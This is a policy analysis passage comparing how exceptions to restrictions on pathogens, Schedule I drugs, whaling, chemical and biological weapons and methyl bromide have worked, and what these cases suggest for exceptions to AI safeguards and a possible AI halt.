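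If the FBI was right, the kind of background checks Congress introduced would probably not have stopped the attack. Ivins was an experienced researcher with a real reason to handle anthrax, and he kept his access for several years after the checks began, so he presumably passed one. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. The laboratory had not looked closely enough at that history.

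Continuing assessment of staff in the top tier is sensible even if Ivins was innocent, because any approved person can change after the first check. But scientists who fear losing their jobs may avoid seeing a psychiatrist, which leaves their illness untreated and their employer less informed. AI providers can monitor what approved users ask for, which is less intrusive than relying mainly on judgements about their minds. However, intent can be hard to infer from requests, as the dual-use questions in Anthropic's five biology cases show.

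### The 2014 funding pause

The select agent rules focus on who holds a pathogen and where. They barely cover most experiments, though a few kinds need prior approval. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Critics of such gain-of-function work feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

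The pause allowed exemptions for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The U.S. Government (2014) told scientists to apply through the agency that funded them. If agency staff thought a project might qualify, the agency's head made the final decision in writing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* puts the later count at 21 and says ten of those eventually got funding through case-by-case exemptions.

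Officials exempted nearly half the projects under a test of urgent necessity, which suggests that either the pause was too broad or they applied the test loosely. Some evidence suggests it was too broad. Researchers had objected that the pause covered work to adapt MERS to mice, which they needed to test vaccines and drugs. A virus that becomes more harmful to mice may pose no greater threat to people, but the rule covered all mammals. A narrower rule would have needed fewer exemptions, as with Anthropic's biology filters.

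Agencies also decided whether the pause covered a project. A decision that it did not had the same effect as an exemption, but the head of the agency did not have to justify it in writing. In 2016 an NIH committee considered proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns against such research, later obtained the committee's emails. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members relied on assumptions instead of checking further. The article does not establish that the experiments were dangerous, but it shows why officials need to record the projects they decide are outside a rule, as well as those they exempt from it.

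Officials expected the review of the policy to take 12 months, but the pause lasted 38 months. Discover reported that some scientists' proposals were out of date by the time they could proceed. The pause had no expiry date and was to end when the government adopted a new policy, so any delay in writing that policy kept scientists waiting longer.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when NIH adopted a review process for viruses that scientists had made more dangerous. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would advise on whether to fund a project, based on whether the work was scientifically sound, whether its benefits justified its risks, and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the experiments, called the process a small step forward but saw a loophole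 in the last test. Some questions can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, and that experiment would pass the test even if the answer was of little use.

In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy, with a waiver for urgent research, to take effect in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to replace it and, in the meantime, suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office, according to PolicyRisk. The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which took more than 14 months.

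The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs and bringing back an extinct one. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban is not limited to named viruses. Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a single independent review body, which can recommend funding if it finds that the work does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The ban generally excludes designing a pathogen on a computer but covers proposals to make it in a laboratory.

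Under the 2026 policy, an emergency no longer exempts research from the ban. If research is critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared health emergency, an agency can ask for an answer within 30 days instead of the usual 90, but the reviewers must still find that the project is not the banned kind. In a new epidemic, for example, a scientist might need to adapt the virus to mice, which changes the range of animals it can infect, another of the seven outcomes. The head of NIH could have exempted this work under the 2014 rules by declaring it urgently necessary, but now the scientist has to persuade the reviewers that the definition does not apply.

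They may agree, because the policy expressly permits the development of vaccines and treatments, and a footnote tells officials to weigh medical benefits against possible harm. In effect, the policy still has a medical exception, but it is part of the definition of what is banned. This makes it hard for a scientist to predict the answer. The health department's account, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the policy as a single, clear standard. Lipsitch, who supports stricter rules, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

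According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But scientists often study drug-resistant strains to learn how a treatment works, and creating resistance is one of the seven outcomes. A rule based on outcomes can catch a dangerous experiment with an unlisted pathogen, but it can also catch routine work that a list of potential pandemic viruses would not cover.

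According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspensions will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage allows until January for the guidance. There seem to be no public reports that either is in place. The suspension has therefore lasted about 19 months. As in 2014, nothing happens automatically if officials miss a deadline.

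Automatic release would be reasonable for tuberculosis projects that an independent scientist had already judged to be low-risk, but reckless for an experiment that might start a pandemic. Officials could also give suspended laboratories money to keep their staff and samples, so that a project they later approve can still go ahead.

The ban covers only federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded work unless it involves select agents. A company can therefore do an experiment that a university cannot get a federal grant for. Under the new policy, universities that take federal money must report such experiments even if someone else pays for them, but wholly private laboratories do not have to.

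### Research on Schedule I drugs

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Nobody may prescribe them, but scientists can register to study them.

To study a banned drug, a scientist applies to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) with a research protocol. It must state the purpose, the amount of the drug needed, the number and species of subjects, the dose and how the laboratory will store the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the scientist's qualifications and the merits of the study, while the DEA assesses the risk that the drug will be diverted to illegal use and may inspect the storage. Many states also require a licence. Once approved, the scientist must keep records of the drug, take regular inventories and renew the registration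 every year. A study on people needs further approvals from the FDA and an ethics board.

The regulations give the two agencies only a few weeks for their main decisions once an application is complete. But Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. Adding a drug or changing a protocol could require another review. Researchers who study Schedule II drugs, such as cocaine and fentanyl, must register but do not need the same review of each protocol. Many researchers therefore choose a drug that is easier to study.

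The extra review can also help keep a drug in Schedule I. A drug leaves the schedule mainly when studies show that it has a medical use, and the rules make those studies slower and more expensive. Preventing diversion is a good reason to require a locked safe and accurate records, but a weaker reason for a year's delay, because a laboratory often holds only a small quantity, and stealing it would add almost nothing to the illegal supply. Under the test in the first section, a dishonest researcher could do little extra harm, so strict vetting does more harm than it prevents.

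### The HALT Fentanyl Act

Traffickers used to evade drug laws by slightly altering the fentanyl molecule. They could sell each new version until officials identified it and added it to a schedule, and by then chemists might have made another. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by how their molecules differ from fentanyl's. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. Substances already listed in another schedule, including fentanyl itself, stay there, so hospitals can still use fentanyl for pain relief.

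A ban on a class of drugs covers substances that nobody has made or tested. Critics warned that some of these might be harmless and others might even work as antidotes to an overdose, but scientists would need Schedule I registration to find out. The Act also gave officials no fast-track process for removing a harmless substance from the ban. Its supporters could reply that testing each substance before banning it would reopen the loophole that traffickers had used.

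Congress dealt with part of the problem by making it easier to research all Schedule I drugs, not just the fentanyl class. Studies qualify for a quicker process if the health, defence or veterans' departments fund or run them, or if the FDA has already cleared the drug for testing in people. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can notify the DEA and start 30 days later. If the scientist is not registered, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or begin formal proceedings to refuse it.

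The Act also lets colleagues at the same institution work under one registration and lets one registration cover several sites in the same city or county. A registered scientist whose drug is newly added to Schedule I can continue working while applying for the new permission. This last provision keeps a rule change from abruptly halting lawful work, as happened to the virus projects in 2014 and the tuberculosis projects in 2025.

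These changes remove repeated checks but keep the first one. NIH reviewers have already judged the science in any study NIH funds, so a second review adds little. Privately funded laboratory work still has to go through the slower process unless it involves a drug that the FDA has cleared for trials. The Act is less than 18 months old, and no one seems to have published figures on how much time it has saved.

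### Separate approval for people, places and projects

The three systems check different things, and the differences explain much of the delay.

| System | Person | Place | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | FBI check | Registration and inspection | Approval for a few kinds of experiment |
| 2026 pathogen funding policy | Checks on foreign ties | Review committee at the institution | Independent review of risky proposals |
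| Schedule I drugs | Review of qualifications | Registration and secure storage | Protocol review, with a quicker route since 2025 |

Approving people and places separately saves work because both approvals can be reused. A cleared scientist can start a new anthrax study without another fingerprint check, and a registered laboratory can hire someone without another building inspection. If the scientist is dismissed, the laboratory can continue. Project approvals are harder to reuse because research changes as results come in. They are worth the delay when an experiment could cause a disaster even if honest researchers run it, such as one that makes a virus spread more easily. For a small amount of a banned drug, checking the researcher and the storage matters more than reviewing the experiment.

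An AI company could divide its checks the same way, vetting a university's security once, clearing each scientist separately, and reviewing individual projects only when they need the most dangerous capabilities. A scientist who moved to another approved university would keep their personal clearance but use the new university's secured accounts.

Who decides also affects the result. The DEA will be blamed if a researcher's drugs reach the street, but probably not if a treatment arrives a year late. NIH has the opposite incentive, because it exists to fund research and has already judged the projects it supports to be valuable. An independent body can avoid both biases, but only if it has enough staff to answer on time. The 2026 pathogen policy asks its reviewers to finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and a project cannot start without their answer. Under the HALT Fentanyl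 Act, by contrast, an eligible scientist with an existing registration can begin after 30 days even if the DEA has not replied.

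## Treaty exceptions for whaling research, germ defence and pesticides

A scientist who wants to study plague or heroin needs approval from a government agency, but a treaty exception is usually claimed by a government, which may have no higher authority to answer to. Japan used a research exception to keep hunting whales for three decades after other countries had agreed to stop. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme behind an exception for protective work on germs. But an exception for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer shrank almost to nothing, because governments had to reapply for it every year.

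### Research permits for whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers that government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, and the whalers may sell the meat. The government must show its plans in advance to scientists at the International Whaling Commission, the members' joint body, but the scientists can only comment.

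This exception became much more valuable in 1982, when the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. The moratorium does not bind Norway and Iceland because they objected to it (Payne, 2014, *Australia v. Japan*). Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, and the next season it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA. Japanese whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales under JARPA over 18 years. In 2005, Japan launched a larger programme, JARPA II, a year before the commission's scientists held their final review of JARPA.

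Australia sued Japan in 2010, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges had to decide whether the whaling was for research, and they could not rely on Japan's view alone. They also did not rely on what Japanese officials privately wanted. Governments often have several aims at once, so motives other than research did not disqualify a programme, but they could not help to justify it either. The stated research goals alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

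The judges therefore asked whether the design and conduct of JARPA II were reasonable ways to reach Japan's stated goals. They did not rule on whether those goals were worthwhile, and they declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed a definition that required peer review and allowed killing whales only when no other method would work. The judges thought this described good research, which the convention does not require.

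The numbers in Japan's plan were the main problem.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 850 | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in each of the next several seasons, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

The minke target was about twice the old programme's, although the two programmes had similar goals and methods. Activists' ships had obstructed the fleet, which helps to explain the low catches. But Japan never revised its targets, and it told the court that it could get meaningful results from far fewer whales, which undermined its case for killing 850 a year. The samples of fin and humpback whales were, by Japan's own calculations, too small to provide the information the plan called for. It is hard to see how scientists working from the research questions would have arrived at these numbers.

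By 2014 Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under its JARPA II research programme and could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it, neither of which dealt with the programme's stated objectives. Researchers elsewhere had learned a lot from living whales, using satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and sound recordings, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*. The International Court of Justice accepted that some of the data Japan wanted could come only from dead whales, but it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods.

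The judges also accepted that Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but said it could not kill extra whales to raise money. They saw signs that funding had influenced the programme's design.

This test is useful because a court can compare a plan with its results without having to judge motives. Reviewers of a medical exception to an AI halt could similarly ask whether a project's stated goal requires a model of the proposed size. But the test was slow and depended on another country being willing to sue. By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed more than 10,000 minke whales under the two programmes. Checking whether Japan had submitted its plans for review would not have stopped the killing, since the judges found by thirteen votes to three that it had met that duty.

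### What Japan did next

The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits but did not forbid research whaling in general. Payne noted that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life, which made another case like Australia's much harder to bring.

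Two months later Japan began a new Antarctic programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. The target was less than half the old one, so the judgment had some effect on paper, but it was still more than three times the fleet's catch in 2012–13. A panel of experts convened by the whaling commission had found that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales. In 2016 the commission declared that research permits would need its approval, but it had no power to enforce this, as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* points out.

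In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and Japan left in June 2019. It then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. This protected Antarctic whales more than the judgment had, but the commission lost its authority over Japan's catches. A country that can leave a treaty may do so if its partners close an exception it depends on, which is a reason to agree on narrow exceptions at the start, before an industry relies on generous ones.

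### Protective work on germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, needs an exception for peaceful work because laboratories have to grow anthrax to make and test a vaccine against it. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), members may hold germs and toxins only if the kind and amount make sense for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) Like the American pathogen policy of 2026, the treaty makes the exception part of the definition of what it bans. It has no exception for weapons designed to spread germs.

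The convention does not specify what quantity is too much, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could block any investigation of itself.

Around the time the treaty opened for signature, Soviet leaders decided to create a new generation of biological weapons using genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how offensive and defensive work had long gone on side by side, often in the same institutes. Much of the defensive work was genuine. Military scientists at what became the Kirov Institute developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, which helped reduce deaths among Soviet farm animals from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. In the 1950s the same institute took the lead in all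 Soviet research on biological weapons.

A visitor who doubted the institute's peaceful purpose could therefore have seen real vaccines. Even the defensive programme's official goals could be used to justify weapons work. One goal was to assess how much damage an enemy's germ "recipes" might do, and a scientist could argue that this required making and testing them.

The new programme also had civilian cover. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons in addition to five military facilities. They operated under the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. A pharmaceutical company has ordinary reasons to buy large fermentation tanks, hire microbiologists and vaccinate its staff, and the exception gave each of these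 signs of a weapons programme an innocent explanation.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing more than 60 people. Zilinskas says the institute mainly mass-produced germs for weapons, though its stated purpose was research on military hygiene. When American officials asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Nobody from outside could inspect the building, and Soviet officials moved production to Kazakhstan.

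Outsiders learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin then admitted that it had broken the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, high-level officials have again claimed that it was purely defensive. The military institutes remain closed to outsiders, so it is still unclear what they do.

The lack of inspection may also have encouraged the violation. In the late 1960s the United States spread false information implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Inspections might not have changed Soviet leaders' minds, but without them American officials had no good way to prove that their laboratories did only protective work.

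### Quantity limits on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also allows research, medical and protective work. For the most dangerous substances, including sarin and mustard gas, it sets numerical limits on the quantities allowed.

| Permitted activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| All of a country's holdings of these substances | One tonne |
| Production at the country's one main facility | Reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, with a combined limit of 500 litres |
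| Production for protective purposes at one other facility | 10 kilograms a year |
| Laboratory work for research or medicine without declaring the site | Less than 100 grams a year |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared production facilities. They can measure a vessel without judging what a chemist intends to do with it. A country can still do research on gas masks and antidotes, but it cannot lawfully build up a stockpile large enough to matter in a war. The United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons when they joined. A member can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, although none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

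These limits do little against small attacks or common chemicals. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a tiny amount of a nerve agent that was not then on the treaty's list. Syria's forces used chlorine as a weapon after Syria joined the treaty in 2013. No cap could cover chlorine, because water companies and factories need so much of it. The general ban on chemical weapons still applied in both cases, and in Syria the organisation's investigators collected evidence and named those responsible.

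A cap on quantity would be less useful for germs, because someone with a legal sample can grow more. Limits on fermentation tanks would be harder to evade, but vaccine factories need large tanks too. Inspectors would have to look for activities with few peaceful explanations, such as filling bombs or testing clouds of live anthrax outdoors. They might miss a small laboratory, but would have had a reasonable chance of noticing something as large as the Soviet programme.

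Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. Treaty members are discussing verification again, but in September they had only five negotiating days left before their working group had to report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

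### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers injected it into the soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, and companies used it to fumigate flour mills and grain stores. It also damages the ozone layer, so a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses.

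Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which the treaty's members adopted in 1997, a use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The applicant country also had to minimise emissions and use existing stocks first, and a developed country had to show that it was researching substitutes. International experts reviewed every condition except market disruption, which the applicant judged for itself. The treaty's members then decided how much to allow.

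Countries had to apply for each year's supply. The experts could recommend less than a country requested or ask for more information, and members had agreed that requests should not increase except in unforeseen circumstances. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the approved amounts. From 2015, the totals below include developing countries.

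| Year | All countries (tonnes) | United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 290 | 0 |
| 2020 | 89 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |

For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked for an exemption for 10,754 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than all other applicants combined, and got most of it. Just before the ban, developed countries could use only 30% of what they had used in 1991. The American exemption came to about 37% of the country's 1991 level, so on paper the ban allowed the United States more methyl bromide than the previous limit had. The Indian magazine Down To Earth (2004) ran a report headlined "Disruptive US" in April, and in December it reported that treaty members had granted developed countries over 2,600 tonnes more for 2005.

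American companies also held stocks of 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005. Even the 2005 stocks exceeded the whole American exemption for that year, although countries were supposed to use existing stocks first. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reasonably notes that stocks are private property and may not be available to the farmers who need them, but this made the condition much weaker than it looked. Members did limit how much of the American exemption could come from new production, so some had to come from stocks.

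Yet the approved total fell by 97% between 2005 and 2014. Actual use probably fell more slowly at first, because farmers could use up old stocks. Countries had to apply every year, which kept pressure on those that were slow to change, since the experts could point to farmers elsewhere who already grew the same crop without the gas.

The pressure worked better in some countries than in others. Australia's exemption stayed at 29 to 30 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2023. The only applicant for 2025 was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which requested 2.85 tonnes. Because of concerns about groundwater, the local government had not allowed it to use the main alternative fumigants. No country applied in 2026.

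When the applications ended, so did some useful reporting, because only applicants had to disclose their stocks. The experts think unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* (2026), surveys have found methyl bromide in use where no exemption applies, and researchers cannot explain emissions in China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Some use can therefore continue after exemptions fall to zero. A duty to report stocks should last until the stocks are gone, even if the exception ends sooner.

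### The quarantine exemption

The Montreal Protocol has a separate exemption for methyl bromide used to fumigate goods so that pests don't spread through trade. The exemption has no cap, and countries do not have to show that they lack an alternative. They used about 8,000 tonnes under it in 2024, half as much as members had approved for critical uses in 2005. Methyl bromide levels in the atmosphere have stopped falling, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel does not expect them to decline much further unless emissions from quarantine fumigation or unknown sources fall.

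It makes sense to treat quarantine differently because an invasive insect can destroy crops or forests across a continent, and an exporter often cannot choose the treatment. India, for example, has required methyl bromide for logs from Uruguay. A strict cap could stop that trade or tempt officials to let untreated goods through.

But the exemption also covers routine treatment before shipment, for which the experts say several alternatives work at least as well. Many governments have trouble distinguishing this treatment from quarantine. The line between quarantine and farming is also open to dispute. The United States is the only country that counts treating the soil of plant nurseries as quarantine, and it reported using up to 1,476 tonnes this way in 2009. Other countries had to justify the same use as critical and eventually gave it up. The American classification has some basis, since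 nursery plants can carry pests to new places, but it moved a large use from an exemption with yearly tests to one without any tests.

Countries can use much less methyl bromide for quarantine. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by using another gas, stripping bark from logs and capturing the methyl bromide after treatment. But some of the fumigation moved to India, where workers now treat the logs on arrival. A country's own figures can therefore exaggerate its progress.

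### What outsiders could check

The treaties differ in what they let outsiders check and in who can act on the results.

| Exception | What outsiders can check | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling research | Whether catches and published results fit the stated goals | A court, if another country sues and the court has jurisdiction |
| Protective work on germs | Very little inside a laboratory | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes action |
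| Protective work on chemical weapons | Whether declared amounts and equipment are within fixed limits | Treaty members, after inspectors report |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | Need, alternatives and stocks, with each yearly application | Treaty members, by refusing the next year's supply |
| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Total production and use, as reported by governments | National governments |

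The treaties also differ in what happens when a government provides too little information. A country that failed to show why its farmers still needed methyl bromide could be allowed less the next year, or none. Soviet officials could keep foreigners out of their laboratories and lose nothing under the Biological Weapons Convention, because other countries had to prove a violation without seeing inside them.

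## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. An end date is when the exception, or a user's approval under it, lapses unless someone renews it.

| Restriction | Who the exception covers | Justification | Check on entry | Monitoring | End date | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Military systems, scientific research | Limits of EU powers, freedom of science | None | None under the Act | None | Unclear boundaries, no record yet |
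| AI safeguards against hacking | Vetted defenders | Head start | Identity, business records, security controls | Usage logs, with some exemptions | None | Good for firms that patch their own code, slow for open source |
| US export order, June 2026 | More than 100 US organisations | Trusted partners | Unpublished criteria | Unpublished | None, but the order ended four days later | Restored some defenders, left out allies |
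| AI biology filters | Vetted life scientists | Medical benefit | Review of the organisation | Usage logs | None | Too new to judge |
| MIRI's draft AI halt | Medical, safety and driving projects | Medical benefit, safety research | Two-thirds vote, safety finding | Inspectors | None | Proposal only |
| Export controls on technology | Research meant for publication | Little leakage from open science | None | None | None | Durable, but nobody measures misuse |
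| Export controls on hacking tools (ACE) | Most private buyers | Rule blocked defenders | Exporter checks the buyer | No routine reports | None | No public figures on misuse |
| Export controls on encryption (ENC) | Most encryption products | Ordinary products are everywhere | Classification request for sensitive products | Yearly or half-yearly reports for many products | None | Widened openly, through published rules |
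| US pathogen controls | Registered laboratories | Vaccines and other research | FBI check, legitimate need | Inspections | Registration needs renewal | No reported thefts in 2004–10, costlier research |
| US pause on virus funding, 2014 | Urgently necessary projects | Public health, national security | Agency head's written decision | Ordinary grant oversight | None | About half the projects exempt |
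| Schedule I drug controls | Registered researchers | Medical knowledge | Qualifications, protocol, storage | Records and inventories | Yearly | Long delays |
| Whaling moratorium | Holders of research permits | Research | The whalers' own government | Scientists could only comment | None | Japan killed over 10,000 minke whales |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Protective work | Vaccine makers need live germs | None | None | None | Cover for the Soviet weapons programme |
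| Chemical Weapons Convention | Small amounts for protection and medicine | Antidotes, masks | Declaration of main sites | International inspectors | None | Limits large stocks, not small attacks |
| Methyl bromide ban, critical uses | Farmers and mills | No feasible substitute | Expert review | Reports on stocks | Yearly | 16,050 tonnes in 2005, no applications in 2026 |
| Methyl bromide ban, quarantine | Shippers of goods | Invasive pests | National officials classify the use | Government figures | None | Still about 8,000 tonnes a year |

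Of these cases, the two methyl bromide exemptions come closest to a controlled comparison. The exemption for farmers required new approval every year and shrank to nothing, while the quarantine exemption requires no such approval and is still large. Exporters often have fewer treatments to choose from than farmers, which explains part of the difference, but New Zealand's cuts suggest that other countries could also have used less methyl bromide.

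Where nobody checked who or what qualified for an exception, there is almost no record of how it was used. Nobody knows how much harmful research the publication test has exempted from export controls, and the world learned the scale of the Soviet programme only because senior scientists defected. A lack of known abuses is reassuring only if someone could have noticed them.

### Which justifications held up

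The argument that a rule blocks harmless work has the best evidence, because whoever applies the rule can count what it blocks. After Anthropic retrained its biology filter, the filter sent about 85% fewer questions to a weaker model, so the company had evidently come to judge most of the earlier blocking unnecessary. Google's estimate that a draft rule on hacking tools would require thousands of licences was also specific enough to test. In both cases, though, much of the remedy was to narrow the rule for everyone, and exceptions were necessary only for the dual-use work that the narrower rule still covered.

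The head-start argument held up for companies that patch their own software, such as Mozilla. For volunteer projects, the head start has produced many more reports than fixes. It is still unknown whether it has prevented attacks. The official who said the June order would give the government time to strengthen its own systems was making the same argument, but there seems to be no public account of what the government did with that time.

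Claims that a rule blocks a large benefit are easy to make but hard to check. Japan's second Antarctic whaling research programme had produced little published science by 2014 for the number of whales it had caught. American farmers said in 2005 that they had no feasible alternative to methyl bromide. They may have been right at first, but the need was temporary, and by 2017 they were no longer requesting any. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. That is evidence that the safeguards hinder those researchers, but it does not establish how much medical benefit the public is losing.

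Few cases test the fear that a rule will lose support if it makes no exception. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 launched and they learned that it rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Anthropic kept the filters and narrowed the biology one two months later, so in this case complaints improved the rule and it survived. Japan, however, left the whaling commission after failing to get what it wanted. We can only predict what would happen with a halt on frontier AI, and the best available theory comes from trade.

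### What it should cost to use an exception

Almost every trade agreement has an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that governments want this clause because they face uncertainty. A leader who signs a trade deal cannot know which industries will be in trouble in five years, or how hard they will lobby for protection.

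In the model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause. They then set their trade barriers repeatedly, and each time a new political shock makes protection more or less tempting. A government that uses the clause pays the penalty, suffers no further retaliation, and returns to the rule in the next period with its reputation intact.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose protecting an industry is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 12 in a bad one, and the whole agreement is worth 10. If the penalty is k, then in a bad year using the clause is worth 12 − k, leaving the agreement is worth 12 − 10 = 2, and keeping the rule is worth 0.

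| Penalty (k) | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Keeps the rule | Uses the clause |
| 11 | Keeps the rule | Leaves the agreement |

When the penalty is 1, the government uses the escape clause every year and the agreement achieves nothing. When it is 11, the agreement ends in the first bad year. With any penalty between 2 and 10, the government uses the clause only in bad years. In the full model, Rosendorff and Milner find that governments bargaining with each other settle on a moderate penalty. They also argue that many trade agreements would never have been politically viable without an escape clause.

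That partly supports giving an AI halt some exceptions, but the same article notes that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no such clauses. A halt resembles arms control at least as much as trade, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it, whereas a country can later remove a tariff.

A well-chosen penalty also fails if an easier way out is available. Under world trade rules, a government that uses the main escape clause has to compensate the exporters it hurts or accept retaliation. It can avoid this by accusing the exporters of unfair trade, so some economists call such complaints "a poor man's" escape clause. American officials did something similar when they classed the treatment of nursery soil as quarantine, which needed no yearly justification. Agencies could also avoid writing an exemption from the 2014 virus pause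 by deciding that the pause did not cover a project. Before setting a condition, officials should check which other exceptions the same applicant could use.

Financial penalties work poorly for AI. In the trade model, the government willing to pay most is the one under most pressure at home. But a ransomware gang or an intelligence service may value a hacking model more than a rural hospital does, so a high fee would drive the hospital away first. AI companies mostly subsidise the users they want instead. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described an earlier version of the company's vetting programme for defenders as free, and its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. A fee that covers the cost of vetting is reasonable for a bank, but the company should waive it for volunteers.

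Reporting is a better penalty because it burdens honest users much less than dishonest ones. A security team already knows which systems it tested and what it fixed. Someone who misused the model would have to make this up, and investigators could later check the false account against the usage logs. Reports should be short, and somebody has to read them. If an AI company asked its members for half-yearly reports, as BIS does for sensitive encryption products, it would learn which members no longer needed the exception.

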